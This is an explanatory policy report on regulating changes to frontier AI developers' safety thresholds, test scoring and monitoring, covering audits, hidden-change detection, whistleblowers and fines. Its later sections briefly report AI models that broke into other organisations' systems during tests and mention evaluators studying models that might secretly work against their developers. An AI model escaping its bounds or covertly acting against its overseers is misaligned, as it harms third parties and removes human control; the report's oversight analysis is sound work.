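Requiring approval only for changes that loosen a test would let a developer make its tests stricter without waiting. It would also halve the regulator's work if the revisions Zhu studied are typical. But the developer would have a reason to describe every change as neutral or stricter, so the regulator would need to be able to check the description.

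If developers must give notice before a change and the regulator's silence counts as consent, developers are protected from a slow regulator, but bad changes can get through when the regulator is too busy to review them. European bank supervisors have two months to object to some changes, which would be a long time for an AI test. The regulator could keep the power to reverse a change later, and could pause the review period if the developer withheld information.

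A plan approved in advance would work like the FDA's change plans for medical software, and would help only with faults that somebody foresaw. Before testing a model, the developer would describe how it will look for leaked tasks, promise to check all 100 whatever the score, and commit to deleting every task that meets a fixed standard. If eight tasks met that standard, the developer could delete them immediately. The plan would remove doubt about when the search began and which tasks it covered. It could also require a separate review if the search removed more than ten tasks. ControlAI's proposal includes a similar shortcut, automatic approval for applications that are substantially similar to existing licences and involve no significant gain in ability.

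Running the old and new methods in parallel shows the effect of a change, but delays the change only if the law also requires the stricter result to apply in the meantime.

Zhu proposes requiring developers to list every material change and its direction, in a form that readers can check against the text. An entry for the leaked tasks might read "Cyber tests: eight of 100 tasks removed after a search for leaks. Effect: new model no longer High. Direction: looser." Zhu would also accept a redline, but a list would spare a busy regulator from working out which edits matter. The EU's AI Office could check the list against the frameworks it already receives. The list would put little burden on developers and delay nothing, but a regulator could respond only after a bad change had taken effect.

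The table assumes that each rule covers system cards as well as frameworks, and that the notice period is 30 days.

| Change | Approval for loosening | Notice with assumed consent | Plan approved in advance | Parallel running | List of every change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass mark rises from 60 to 65 | Waits for a decision | Waits 30 days | Outside the plan | Shows 63 against both marks | Listed as looser |
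| Eight leaked tasks removed | Waits for a decision | Waits 30 days | Takes effect at once if the search followed the plan | Shows 63% and 59.8% | Listed as looser, no delay |
| Average attempt replaces best of five | Waits for a decision | Waits 30 days | Outside the plan | Shows 63 and about 45 | Listed as looser |
| Developer rereads "High" to require a second ability | Waits only if the rule covers interpretations | Waits only if the rule covers interpretations | Covered only if the plan fixes the meaning | Shows the same score twice | Listed only if interpretations count |
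| High no longer triggers monitoring | Waits for a decision | Waits 30 days | Outside the plan | Shows the same score twice | Listed as looser |

A change outside the plan would go through whatever ordinary procedure the law provided.

Only the approved plan and the two reporting duties would let the honest correction go ahead without delay. None of the designs would reliably cover the rereading if the law applied only to edited text. Even if the law applied more broadly, parallel running would miss the rereading unless the developer also had to report the rating and safeguards that each reading produced, because the score is the same under both.

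Comparing safeguards before and after a change would help when a developer had already applied a clause and later read it differently. It would not have settled the February dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, because OpenAI had never applied the clause on misalignment safeguards before. In such cases, if the wording reasonably supports two meanings, the law could make the developer follow the one that requires the safeguard until the regulator agrees otherwise. OpenAI would then have needed either the safeguards or the regulator's consent for large-scale internal use of the model. Its broad reading of Critical for Astra would have needed no permission, because that reading added protection.

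A law could combine several of these designs. For example, it could require the invented developer to list every change, follow its approved plan for leaked tasks, and give 30 days' notice before any other change that removed a safeguard. The leaked tasks would then cause no delay, but the other four changes would have to wait. The regulator could require full approval only for changes that might lead to the release or theft of a model's weights, because those outcomes are the hardest to reverse.

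#### Adjusting the rule to the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate frontier developers as whole companies because, they argue, many risks come from a company's practices rather than the properties of a single model. They take no position on how strict the rules should be. In one of their examples, a company must regularly disclose the dangerous abilities it has found in any of its systems and how it looked for them. A regulator with several years of such reports could notice a series of small changes that all lowered ratings, even if each seemed reasonable alone.

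Rosenbacke and colleagues want a supervisor that can first question a company, then warn it, and then issue an order. For thresholds, this could mean that developers initially only have to give notice of changes, and need approval only after misdescribing one. The supervisor would then spend most of its time on developers that had misdescribed a change.

However, strong powers have little effect if nobody expects the regulator to use them. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite Switzerland's financial regulator, which had broad powers over the bank Credit Suisse and had expressed concerns for years. It never used its strongest power, and the bank collapsed in 2023.

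### Emergencies and appeals

Developers sometimes have to make a change before a regulator can approve it. If only loosening a rule requires approval, they can tighten one in an emergency without an exception, but they may also have to remove a safeguard quickly. For instance, a developer whose monitoring software began leaking customers' data might have to switch it off the same day. The law could allow this for a few days if the developer told the regulator immediately and restricted the model's use until it had a replacement. Without a time limit, a developer could keep renewing the emergency until the change became permanent.

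A regulator may need to act quickly too. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90, so together they could restrict a model for 135 days before the Secretary had to make a fresh finding. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the risk was too urgent.

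These powers would rarely apply to a disputed rating, because a model that loses its High rating through a doubtful deletion may be more dangerous than its developer admits without posing an imminent catastrophe. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification of AI companies, supports the bill but wants the government to have more ways to make companies fix weaknesses early. The draft law that Anthropic has shown to members of Congress gives fewer people the power to act, since only a federal judge could suspend a model, at the Commerce Department's request. CNA quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI calling the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

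The FRONTIER Act would also stop states from adding new transparency obligations about catastrophic risk, which could prevent New York from requiring notice before a threshold changes. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that the bill was with a House committee and that its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, hoped for a November hearing.

Developers would need a way to challenge a regulator that wrongly refused a change. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer could seek a fast hearing on an emergency order, where the Secretary would have to justify the restriction, and could then go to federal court. In an ordinary application to loosen a threshold, it would make more sense for the developer to carry the burden of proof, because it wants to remove an existing protection and holds most of the evidence.

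Rosenbacke and colleagues recommend a fast right of appeal and a short emergency stop that only an independent body can extend. They also recommend that the supervisor publish the name and reason behind every override and record its own decisions not to act. For the eight leaked tasks, an appeal panel could examine the search records and ask an outside tester to check all 100 tasks for leaks. The High rating would stay in force during the appeal, so the panel would need to decide within weeks.

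## How would an unapproved change be found?

An approval rule only works if somebody can discover changes a developer made without approval. The chance of discovery also affects how large the penalty has to be. An investigator may need to show that a document changed, that a test or its scoring changed, or that the change altered a model's rating. Each requires different records, and outsiders can get the documents much more easily than the test results.

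| What an investigator has to show | Records needed | Who has them now |
|---|---|---|
| A document changed | Every version, with dates | The public, if somebody saved a copy |
| A test or its scoring changed | The tasks, software settings, scoring rule and pass mark used each time | Mostly the developer |
| The change altered a rating | The result of every attempt, and a saved copy of the model in case of a rerun | The developer |

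### Changes to documents

Anyone can save a copy of a published framework and compare it with a later copy. Zhu stored each file with its source and its hash, a short string that a program calculates from the file's contents. Changing a single character produces a different hash, so comparing hashes makes quiet replacements like Meta's easy to catch, even when the file's name and version number stay the same.

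The method works only if somebody saved the older file. Fourteen of Zhu's files came from the Internet Archive, a nonprofit that keeps copies of web pages, and Zhu could not retrieve three versions known to have existed. An archive may also date a change only roughly. If it saved a page on March 1 and again on March 20, the edit could have happened on any day in between, so an investigator could not tell from those copies whether it came before or after the developer released a model on March 10.

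The Midas Project, which challenged OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex, runs AI Policy Watchtower, a monitor that logs edits to AI companies' policy documents, including unannounced ones. Outside monitors cost little to run, but they have no access to confidential reports, and somebody still has to judge whether each edit is material. Requiring developers to deposit every version with the regulator on the day it takes effect would fill the gaps in the archives at little cost.

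### Changes to tests

To show that a test changed, an investigator needs the original test, including the tasks, the tools and time the model had, the number of attempts, the scoring rule and the pass mark. Developers have good reasons not to publish all of this. Published tasks can end up in the training data of later models, and some biology tasks could help an attacker.

A developer can keep a test secret and still be able to prove later what it contained. Before testing, the developer puts the tasks, settings and pass mark in one file, adds a long random number and publishes the file's hash. An auditor who later receives the file can recalculate the hash and check whether it matches the published one. Without the random number, an outsider might be able to guess the file's contents. For example, if the file contained only a pass mark, they could hash "55", "56" and so on until one matched.

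A matching hash doesn't prove that the developer used the test honestly, because the developer could publish hashes for several versions of a test and later reveal only the version with the convenient result. A rule would therefore need to make the developer account for every hash it had published.

Retesting an older model can also reveal a change. If a developer's previous model solved 50 of 100 tasks last year and solves only 42 on supposedly the same test today, the eight-point drop would be worth investigating. A three-point drop could easily be chance, given how much single runs of an unaltered model vary.

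### Effects on a rating

The invented model made five attempts at each of 100 tasks. If the developer kept all 500 results, an auditor could recalculate the score under any of the scoring rules, with or without the eight leaked tasks, and would not need to rerun the model. The auditor could not do this from the final total alone.

Stored results are not enough if the developer changed how it tested the model, for example by giving it fewer tools. The auditor would then have to rerun the saved model under the old settings, and a single rerun could mislead. Suppose repeated runs average 63 with a standard deviation of 3, so that about two-thirds of them fall between 60 and 66. A single rerun would score below 60 about one time in six, wrongly suggesting that the model had never been High. The average of nine reruns would fall below 60 less than one time in 500.

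Some ratings, including OpenAI's, depend partly on judgement, so a recalculated score might not show what the company would have decided. The auditor would also need notes written at the time of the decision, like the written evaluations that nuclear operators must keep.

### The European Commission's powers

Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the European Commission can require a developer to provide its technical documentation and any further information needed to check compliance. The documentation must describe evaluation methods and results, but the act does not expressly require developers to keep the result of every attempt.

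If that information is insufficient, Article 92 allows the Commission to evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access to the model through the developer's API or other technical means, including source code. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from its panel of scientific experts. The Commission has been able to use these powers since August 2026.

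For the invented model, the AI Office could ask for both task lists and all 500 results. A new evaluation would be less useful for proving the change, because it would show what the model can do now rather than what the developer knew when it switched off the monitoring. The AI Office also has to know what to ask for. The unredacted frameworks and Model Reports that developers send it may provide clues, but a new scoring rule might not stand out to an official who had never seen the old one.

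### California's auditor laws

On September 9, 2026, California enacted two laws regulating the people who audit AI. SB 813 allows the state to designate "independent verification organizations", auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). AB 1405 creates a register for anyone who audits the internal controls an AI system needs to comply with state law (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026).

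Neither law requires developers to be audited. SB 813 expressly rules out such a requirement, although it allows a court hearing a claim for harm to treat an audit as relevant evidence. Illinois's July 2026 law does require annual independent audits of major frontier developers, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026).

Governor Gavin Newsom brought two of the deadlines forward in State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), signed on September 18.

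| Step | Deadline in the law | Deadline in the order |
|---|---|---|
| Publish criteria for verification organisations | January 1, 2028 | May 1, 2027 |
| Open the register of auditors | January 1, 2029 | December 1, 2027 |
| Ban audits by unregistered auditors | January 1, 2029 | Not changed |

Under AB 1405, an auditor must report its results and evidence, whether the developer followed its own safety standards within the scope of the audit, and any important information it could not obtain. It must keep the supporting records for at least ten years. If the invented developer refused to hand over its original task list, an auditor checking those tests would have to say so in the report. But the auditor gives the report to the developer, and AB 1405 does not require either of them to publish it or send it to the state.

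An audit of compliance with a published framework might also leave out a pass mark that appears only in a system card.

To keep audits independent, the laws also bar auditors from evaluating their own work and bar anyone taking part in an audit from negotiating for a job with the developer. Auditors cannot assign anyone to an audit who, as an employee of the developer in the previous 12 months, had significant responsibility for what is being audited. SB 813 prohibits verification organisations from accepting payment that depends on the result, but developers can still choose and pay them.

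### Evaluators inside companies

An auditor who arrives a year later can investigate the eight deletions only if the records survive, but an evaluator working inside the company might see them happen. In the September order, Newsom asked for advice on requiring large developers to host verification organisations on site, and on having those organisations verify the frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that developers must file.

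In November, the state's experts replied with recommendations that include mandatory independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The evaluators would give state regulators their unredacted findings (UA.News, *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*).

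In *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, Wiblin supports the plan and explains that developers would have to prove their own compliance. A developer that had deleted its old task list could then no longer benefit from the lack of evidence. But Wiblin warns that there are not yet enough qualified evaluators to audit every company in depth. The recommendations need legislation, and a law passed in 2027 would by default take effect in January 2028.

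OpenAI already has agreements with four evaluators, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Depending on the assessment, they can receive saved versions of models, source code, evaluation data and access to monitoring systems, which is most of what an auditor would need to rerun an old test.

However, each organisation has a specific assignment. For example, Apollo will study whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and METR will assess alignment and monitoring during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce comes closest to checking the tests themselves, because it will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment evaluations. No organisation is reported to have the task of checking whether OpenAI has changed a pass mark or scoring rule.

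### The Gujarat experiment

Evaluators who depend on a developer's goodwill may hesitate to report bad news. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships with the [AI] labs", according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested a way to reduce such pressure.

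Gujarat required certain factories to have private auditors measure their pollution, and each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, studied 473 factories over two years. They randomly selected about half for a new system with these features:

- Random assignment decided which auditor each factory got.
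- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in chimney gas, but the engineers' measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit. Across all the pollutants studied, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system reduced that share by about 80%, to roughly 6%.

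Pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical variation in readings, mainly because the factories that polluted most cut back. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, which suggests that the incentives mattered more than the auditors' personal honesty. But the researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment does not show what random assignment would achieve without the repeated measurements.

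#### Applying it to AI audits

Frontier developers also choose many of their evaluators, so a similar reform might help. According to CalMatters, the November recommendations suggest that California consider having officials assign evaluations to auditors. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body that would accredit auditors, fund them through industry fees and assign their work. But the fee system would be opt-in, so a developer that expected a bad result might stay out.

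The repeated measurements would be the easiest part to copy. A second team could recalculate scores from stored results or rerun a sample of tests. This is in some ways simpler than remeasuring emissions from a factory chimney, which change from day to day, because a saved model stays the same.

Assigning auditors at random would be harder. It works best with many interchangeable auditors, but few organisations can test AI models for advanced hacking or biological abilities, and each would need time to learn a developer's internal systems. A regulator could preserve most of that knowledge by assigning an evaluator for several years and having a different team repeat some of its work.

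Unlike Gujarat's auditors, AI auditors would also have to check the history of the threshold. In Gujarat, the state set the pollution limits, so an accurate reading was enough to show whether a factory had broken them. An AI auditor could confirm a score of 63 and still miss that the developer had raised its threshold from 60 to 65.

The researchers had readings from hundreds of factories in Gujarat, so they could see that suspiciously many fell just below the limit. There are too few frontier models for a similar statistical test, so a single score of 59.8% proves little. An audit might also change nothing if only the developer reads it, whereas Gujarat's auditors reported to a regulator that could punish factories.

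### Whistleblowers

An employee may know something that no test record shows, such as a manager's request to get a model below 60. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) protects employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. It covers reports to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people within the company, if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports.

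These conditions could exclude the employee who knows about the eight deletions. If the task list was in the framework and the developer sold the model without amending it, the employee could report a breach. But if the list was only in a system card and the developer openly explained the new score, there might be no breach to report. The employee would then have to reasonably believe that the change created a specific and substantial danger. An approval rule in the same act would make this simpler, because the unapproved change would itself be a breach.

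The November recommendations would extend protection to contractors, who may help run tests, and to former employees, since some people speak up only after leaving. AB 1405 protects auditors' employees only when they report that the auditor has broken the rules, so it does not protect those who report a developer's hidden change.

Regulators cannot rely on whistleblowers alone, because an insider has to recognise the problem and be willing to take a personal risk. But insiders may be the only source when staff avoid leaving written evidence, as some at JPMorgan tried to do.

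### Telling an honest correction from a manipulated one

After learning that the hypothetical developer removed eight leaked tasks, an investigator still has to judge whether the correction was honest, which is harder. The records should show who requested the search for leaks and when. A search planned before testing is more credible than one that began an hour after the model scored 63. The later search may still be honest, because an unexpectedly high score is a sensible reason to look for leaks.

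The best check is to search for leaks among all 100 tasks by the same standard. If none of the 37 tasks the model failed had leaked, the developer's score of 55 out of 92, or 59.8%, is right. If just one had leaked, removing all nine leaked tasks would leave 55 out of 91, or 60.4%, and the model would still be rated High. An auditor with access to the training data could repeat the search and find out whether any failed task had leaked, without knowing the developer's motives.

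The auditor could also replace the eight leaked tasks with new ones that require the same skills but have different answers. The model solved 55 of the other 92 tasks, so if it solved at least five of the replacements, its score would be at least 60 out of 100. This would suggest that its success did not depend mainly on memory, although eight tasks are a small sample. The new tasks might also be easier or harder than the originals, so the auditor would need to test them on other models first.

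Honest corrections can still produce biased ratings if a developer looks for errors only when it dislikes the result. Suppose it searches for leaks whenever a model scores above 60, but never looks for broken tasks when a model scores below 60. Each correction may be right, but the developer will fix errors that make models look dangerous and miss errors that make them look safe. An auditor could find this pattern by comparing its records of these searches for several models, including those that were never close to a High rating.

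None of these checks can prove what the developer intended. A plan approved in advance would largely remove the need to prove intent if it covered every model and required the developer to keep the evidence. If the evidence was missing, the original score of 63 would stand.

### What an auditor may publish

An auditor usually cannot publish all the evidence behind its conclusion. Releasing a test's tasks would spoil the test, and a detailed account of weaknesses in a developer's monitoring could help people evade that monitoring. Developers also want to protect trade secrets, such as how they train their models.

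California's laws allow considerable secrecy. Under SB 813, verification organisations' annual reports describe their methods and funding, not their findings about each developer. The organisations can redact these reports to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must explain the redactions as far as possible and keep the full information for five years. SB 53 also exempts incident reports, summaries of risk assessments and employees' reports from the state's public records law.

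An auditor could publish the basic facts of a change without revealing the confidential contents of any task. In the invented case, it could disclose that the developer removed eight of 100 tasks, that the score fell from 63% to 59.8%, and that the model lost its High rating as a result. It could also state whether it had checked all 100 tasks for leaks. The public would still have to trust the auditor's judgement that the eight tasks had leaked, but the regulator could give the unredacted evidence to a second auditor and publish whether the two agreed.

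## What penalties would deter unapproved changes?

The economist Gary Becker described the standard way to calculate a deterrent fine in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). A company compares what it would gain by breaking a rule with what it would expect to lose. If the gain is g, the fine is F and the chance of having to pay it is p, breaking the rule does not pay when

pF ≥ g, which means F ≥ g ÷ p.

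Suppose the invented developer gains $50 million by removing its model's High rating without approval and selling the model without monitoring. If it has a one-in-five chance of being caught and punished, the fine must be at least $250 million (50 ÷ 0.2) to deter it.

A court might also make the developer give up the gain. The developer would then keep the $50 million only if it escaped, so the condition becomes

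F ≥ (1 − p)g ÷ p.

The fine needed falls to $200 million, although a developer that is caught still loses $250 million in total.

| Chance of punishment | Fine needed if the developer keeps the gain | Fine needed if it gives up the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $100 million | $50 million |
| 20% | $250 million | $200 million |
| 10% | $500 million | $450 million |
| 5% | $1 billion | $950 million |

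An unapproved change is less likely to be punished than noticed, because the regulator must also bring a case and win it. If auditors noticed 40% of unapproved changes, and the regulator brought a case over each of these and won half, the chance of punishment would be 20%.

Courts may also find it hard to take back the whole gain. They could estimate the profit from selling a model three weeks early, but they could not easily undo the lead those weeks gave the developer over its competitors, so the fine should probably be closer to the higher figure.

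Economists often recommend basing fines on the harm a violation causes, so that a company can still break a rule when the benefit exceeds the harm. That reasoning is weaker when there is an approval process, because a developer with a good reason for a change can apply for approval instead of breaking the rule. The harm from a wrongly removed safeguard is also much harder to estimate than the developer's profit.

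### Fines in current AI laws

Current AI laws do not require approval, so they could punish the removal of the eight leaked tasks only indirectly, for example if the developer broke its own framework or misled the public about the score. Their maximum fines still show how much money a developer would risk.

| Law | Maximum fine | Largest gain it could deter at p = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| California | $1 million per violation | $200,000 |
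| New York, from January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | $200,000, then $600,000 |
| European Union | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $300 million, for a company with turnover of $50 billion |

A company with annual turnover of $50 billion takes in $1 million about every ten and a half minutes. A single Californian fine of that size would therefore do little to deter it, even if it were certain to be caught.

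Legislators in both states considered larger fines. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists a cut in the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million among the changes that addressed opponents' concerns. *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, reports that New York's limits were $10 million and $30 million before amendments lowered them. But if the chance of punishment were 20%, even a $30 million fine would deter only changes worth up to $6 million to the developer.

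The EU limit is much higher. For the company with turnover of $50 billion, 3% is $1.5 billion, and a fine of that size would outweigh a $50 million gain if the chance of punishment were above about 3.3%. The €15 million alternative matters only for companies with turnover below €500 million.

However, a developer may not expect the maximum fine. *Article 101* of the EU AI Act requires fines to be proportionate and to reflect the nature, gravity and duration of the breach. If the company expected a fine of a tenth of the maximum, or $150 million, a 20% chance of paying it would amount to an expected loss of $30 million, which would not outweigh a gain of $50 million.

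A law could instead link the fine to the gain. An analysis of a 2025 antitrust bill, published by the California Legislature, describes a maximum corporate fine of $6 million or twice the gain or loss from the violation, whichever is greater. For the invented developer, twice the gain would be $100 million. That would be enough to deter the change if the chance of punishment were at least 50%, or at least a third if the developer also had to give up the gain. If the chance were 20%, the fine would have to be five times the gain, or four times if the developer also had to give up the gain.

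#### Counting violations

The Californian and New York limits apply to each violation, so the total depends heavily on how a court counts violations. SB 53 does not specify how to count them. Suppose the invented developer broke its framework by selling the model for 90 days without monitoring. A court could treat that as one violation, with a maximum fine of $1 million, or as 90 violations, with a maximum of $90 million. A misleading claim in the system card could count as another violation. The total would reach $250 million only if the court counted by the day and the sales lasted about eight months.

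A neighbouring Californian AI law is clearer about daily penalties. It sets a penalty of $5,000 per violation and counts each day as a separate violation, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.4*. OpenAI or another defendant could argue that legislators knew how to write a daily penalty and chose not to include one in SB 53.

New York State Senate's *Section 1427* (2026) does not define a "subsequent violation". If the invented developer broke its framework and then misdescribed the score, the $3 million limit might apply to the second violation immediately, or only after a court had ruled on the first. At $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one, the state would need to prove 84 violations to reach $250 million.

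New York also has a small daily penalty. Its regulator can charge a large developer $1,000 a day for failing to file a disclosure statement or to correct false information, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). If the regulator required these statements to include current thresholds, a developer that hid a change for a year would owe about $365,000. Under the proposed RAISE Act 2.0, fines of $3 million a day would reach $250 million in 84 days.

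#### State of mind

In the EU, the Commission can penalize a developer only if it finds that the developer acted "intentionally or negligently". Carelessness would be enough, such as checking for leaks only among tasks the model had solved. The Commission would not have to prove that the hypothetical developer deleted the eight tasks in order to lose the High rating.

SB 53's penalty section bases the fine on the severity of the violation and doesn't mention intent or negligence. The law's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith applies only to the ban on misleading statements. A developer that broke its own framework by mistake could therefore still be fined, though a court might consider an honest mistake less severe. New York's penalty section also mentions only severity.

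#### Who can bring a case

In California and New York, only the state Attorney General can seek these penalties. Customers and victims of an attack cannot sue under either act for a breach of its reporting rules. But California lets employees sue over retaliation, as National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) notes. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

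Relying on one official keeps out weak private claims, but no one seeks penalties if that official is busy or unwilling. The Attorney General can still use other laws, since SB 53 leaves existing remedies in place. California's lawsuit against OpenAI relies on two of those laws.

In the EU, the European Commission can impose fines without going to court first. Companies that build products on a developer's model can complain to the Commission. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (European Commission, 2026) gives the developer at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings, in no more than 50 pages. The Commission normally has five years to impose a fine, and if the conduct was continuing, that period starts when the conduct ends. Steps in an investigation restart the period, up to a general limit of ten years. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

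The Commission can also fine a developer, up to the same 3% limit, for withholding information or giving misleading answers. This matters for hidden changes because the developer holds most of the evidence. California's Attorney General says the state doesn't know the full extent of the incidents because OpenAI gave incomplete answers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). But SB 53 contains no separate fine for failing to answer, so the state must rely on its general powers to enforce subpoenas.

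#### Enforcement so far

No fine under these AI laws had been reported by early December 2026, and New York's penalties were not yet in force. California was seeking $2,500 per violation from OpenAI under the state's consumer protection law. At that rate, a $200 million penalty would require 80,000 violations. The lawsuit was the first by a state over the cyberattacks, and Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that other attorneys general were investigating breaches tied to OpenAI's models.

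The Commission sent its first formal requests for information to AI developers on August 29, less than four weeks after its powers took effect. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that one set of requests covered security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models already on the market. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI as early as December, though this could be delayed until January.

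Those investigations concern models that broke into other organisations' systems during tests. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026) reports that the Commission has also asked how the companies have changed their risk assessments since, and that it had not yet imposed any sanction. The companies' answers could give the Commission an early look at revised ratings.

### Could a higher fine lead to fewer inspections?

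Becker's formula treats the chance of punishment as fixed. In practice, a regulator decides how often to inspect, and it may inspect less if it thinks a large fine already deters violations. The political scientist George Tsebelis developed this argument in *Penalty Has No Impact on Crime* (1990), using a model called the inspection game.

Suppose an inspection costs the regulator $2 million and always reveals an unapproved change, and that catching one prevents harm the regulator values at $20 million. Inspecting is then worthwhile only if there is at least a 10% chance (2 ÷ 20) that the developer has made an unapproved change. If the developer would gain $50 million from the change and would be fined F million dollars if caught, it makes the change only if the chance of inspection is below 50 ÷ F.

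The only stable outcome is for the developer and the regulator to both act unpredictably, each with probabilities that leave the other indifferent between its options. If the developer never broke the rule, the regulator would stop inspecting, and the developer would then start breaking it. If the regulator always inspected, the developer would comply, and the inspections would be a waste of money.

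| Fine | Chance of inspection | Chance of an unapproved change |
|---|---|---|
| $250 million | 20% | 10% |
| $500 million | 10% | 10% |

Doubling the fine halves the inspections and leaves the number of violations unchanged. The violation rate depends only on the regulator's costs and benefits, so cheaper inspections would reduce it. If an inspection cost $1 million, the rate would fall to 5%.

This result applies only if the fine is larger than the gain. If the maximum fine is $1 million and the gain is $50 million, the developer would break the rule even if it expected an inspection every time. Raising the fine above $50 million would then make a large difference, so the inspection game is a poor argument for keeping California's present limit.

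The regulator must also be free to cut inspections. If the law required it to inspect 20% of the time regardless of the fine, a $500 million fine would produce an expected penalty of $100 million, twice the gain. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) analyses a model in which an auditor commits to an inspection policy before people decide whether to lie. It found that increasing the penalty could only help the auditor and overall welfare, even when people responded in the way worst for the auditor. The model has a very large number of small participants, such as benefit claimants, whereas an AI regulator would deal with a few powerful companies that could lobby against inspections.

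People may not behave as the inspection game predicts either. In a laboratory experiment published in 2009, the sociologist Heiko Rauhut found that harsher punishment led inspectors to inspect less, as Tsebelis had predicted, but also reduced offences. The participants were students playing for small sums, so the result is weak evidence about a company deciding whether to release a model. Still, it supports setting a minimum number of inspections, as a precaution, in the same law that raises the fine.

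### Evidence from finance

#### The Crédit Agricole fines

The conduct in a case against the French banking group Crédit Agricole closely resembles what an AI approval rule would punish. Banks in the EU need their supervisor's permission before they count newly issued shares as their highest-quality capital. In 2018 the European Central Bank (ECB) fined three companies in the group €4.3 million, €300,000 and €200,000 for doing this without permission.

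The breach was acting without permission, so the ECB did not have to show that the shares were poor-quality capital or that anyone had lost money. An approval rule for AI would simplify enforcement in the same way. The regulator would need to prove that the developer had removed eight tasks without permission, but not that the tasks were free of leaks.

In 2020 the EU's General Court agreed that the companies had broken the rule but annulled all three fines, because the ECB had not adequately explained how it calculated them. The Commission could face the same problem when fining AI developers, since Article 101 lists factors for setting a fine but no formula. A published method, such as a multiple of the estimated gain adjusted for intent, would make the Commission's fines easier to defend.

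The case provides little evidence of how well such fines deter. The ECB could have imposed fines of up to 10% of annual turnover or twice the profit from the breach, but it chose amounts that were small for a large banking group. A bank also needs its supervisor's cooperation on many other matters throughout the year, and it may worry more about harming that relationship than about a fine of a few million euros.

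#### Penalties that depend on intent

US law sets three levels of daily penalty for banks that file false or misleading financial reports. The statute for national banks gives the base amounts, which regulators increase for inflation.

| What the bank did | Basic maximum per day | Maximum after 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Made an inadvertent error despite having reasonable procedures to prevent it | $2,000 | $60,000 |
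| Filed a false or misleading report in any other way | $20,000 | $600,000 |
| Filed one knowingly or with reckless disregard for its accuracy | $1 million, or 1% of the bank's assets if that is less | $30 million for a large bank |

The penalty grows until the bank corrects the report, so delay is expensive. The bank also has to prove that an error was inadvertent, which gives it a reason to keep good records. Both features would suit penalties for unapproved changes to AI test results.

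An AI regulator could put the eight deletions at any of the three levels. The lowest would apply if the developer had a sound procedure for finding leaks and filed the wrong task list by accident. The middle level would apply if staff carelessly checked only the solved tasks, and the highest if a manager had asked them to find enough deletions to get the score below 60. But even the highest penalty, at $1 million a day, would take 250 days to reach the $250 million in the example, so the rates would need to be higher for a developer with much more at stake than a typical bank.

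#### Losses of reputation

A company that misreports may also lose the trust of its investors and customers. *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) studied 585 US companies that faced enforcement action for misrepresenting their finances between 1978 and 2002. Legal penalties averaged $23.5 million per company. Losses from damaged reputation were more than 7.5 times the total legal penalties.

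Karpoff and colleagues estimated reputational losses from share prices. When misreporting was revealed, a company lost the value it had gained by misreporting, plus about $3.08 for every dollar of that false value. They attributed about $0.36 of the extra loss to expected legal penalties and the other $2.71 or so to reputation, because investors expected the company to sell less or pay more for credit. They calculated the reputational loss by subtracting the other losses from the total, so it may include the effect of other bad news that investors learned at the same time. The sample also contains only cases that regulators pursued, which are probably worse than average.

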